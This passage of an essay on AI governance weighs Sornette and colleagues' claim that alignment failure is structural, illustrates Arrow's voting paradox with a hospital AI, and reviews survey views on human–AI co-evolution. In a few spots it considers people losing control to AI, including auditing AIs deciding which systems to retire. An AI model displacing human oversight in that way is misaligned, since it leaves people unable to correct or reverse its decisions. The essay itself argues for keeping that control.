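Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, make the most developed case. They argue that societies have always pursued contradictory aims, such as economic growth and a stable climate, and survived because decisions were slow and the damage mostly stayed local. AI that matched human intelligence in all areas would remove these delays and push the contradictions to a critical point. As an early example, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another within milliseconds caused extreme swings in share prices. They therefore want "co-evolutionary resilience" instead of steady-state control. Institutions and norms would adapt along with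 AI, and barriers between sectors would stop a failure in finance, say, from spreading to government.

They also argue that AI could not serve humanity's interests, because humanity has no consistent set of interests. They rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In a small example of the basic difficulty, three regions of equal size vote on whether to expand a hospital AI, keep it as it is or withdraw it.

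| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Expand | Keep | Withdraw |
| Centre | Keep | Withdraw | Expand |
| South | Withdraw | Expand | Keep |

Two of the three regions prefer expanding the AI to keeping it, two prefer keeping it to withdrawing it, and two prefer withdrawing it to expanding it. Each option loses to another by majority vote, so majority voting can't identify a best one. Arrow proved that no method of combining such rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

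This is a good argument against building one fixed goal into AI, but it also makes human control more important. If a majority always prefers some other option, whichever one is in force when people lose control will stay in force by accident. Sornette and colleagues also stress how quickly moral views can change, as when many democracies accepted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. When views can change that fast, people have more reason to keep their decisions reversible.

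Sornette and colleagues are closer to the defenders of control than their phrase suggests. They recommend delays and several stages of approval before AI makes irreversible decisions, limits on how fast companies deploy it, ways to pause deployment, and early warnings that power is becoming entrenched. They reject obedience to a fixed goal, but people don't have to agree on a fixed goal to keep the ability to correct AI.

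The main disagreement is about how much people can still choose. Sornette and colleagues call it naive to think that anyone can simply halt technological progress. They expect a global change of regime around 2050, give or take 20 years, based on long-run trends in population, the economy and technology. A forty-year window is of little use to a legislator. The companies' pauses in 2026 were short, but they show that developers can stop some work when they want to.

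Some experts in the Elon survey were more enthusiastic about people and AI changing together. David Vivancos, who runs a data company in Madrid, compared resisting AI to resisting the evolution of language. The comparison is weaker than it looks, although it would hold for Belmar. A hospital with trained staff can withdraw an AI system, while nobody can withdraw a language.

The futurist John Smart expects a symbiosis between people and AI. He says that people are domesticating AI as they once domesticated animals, and retiring the systems that do not cooperate. This describes human control, since farmers decided which animals to breed. But Smart also welcomes a growing reliance on AI systems that audit other AI systems. If the auditing systems came to decide which systems to retire, people would no longer control the domestication. Co-evolution alone would not ensure that people benefit,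 because parasites also evolve with their hosts.

Another respondent, the interfaith leader Angela Butts Chester, separates adaptive resilience, which helps people cope, from "agency-based resilience", the capacity to judge, contest and reshape the conditions they are adapting to. Walker and colleagues would count reshaping conditions as adaptability, so her second kind is close to what they meant by the term. Her distinction is still useful because when people talk about adapting to AI, they often mean only coping.

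People might also give control away deliberately. Belmar's voters could decide in a fair referendum that AI governs better than they do and that they never want to overrule it again. It is hard to say that this would wrong the voters, since they chose it, but they could not reverse the decision if they changed their minds, and their children would have had no vote. They could get most of the benefits by letting AI run their services under a law that expires every ten years, provided they keep paying for enough trained staff that they could refuse to renew it.
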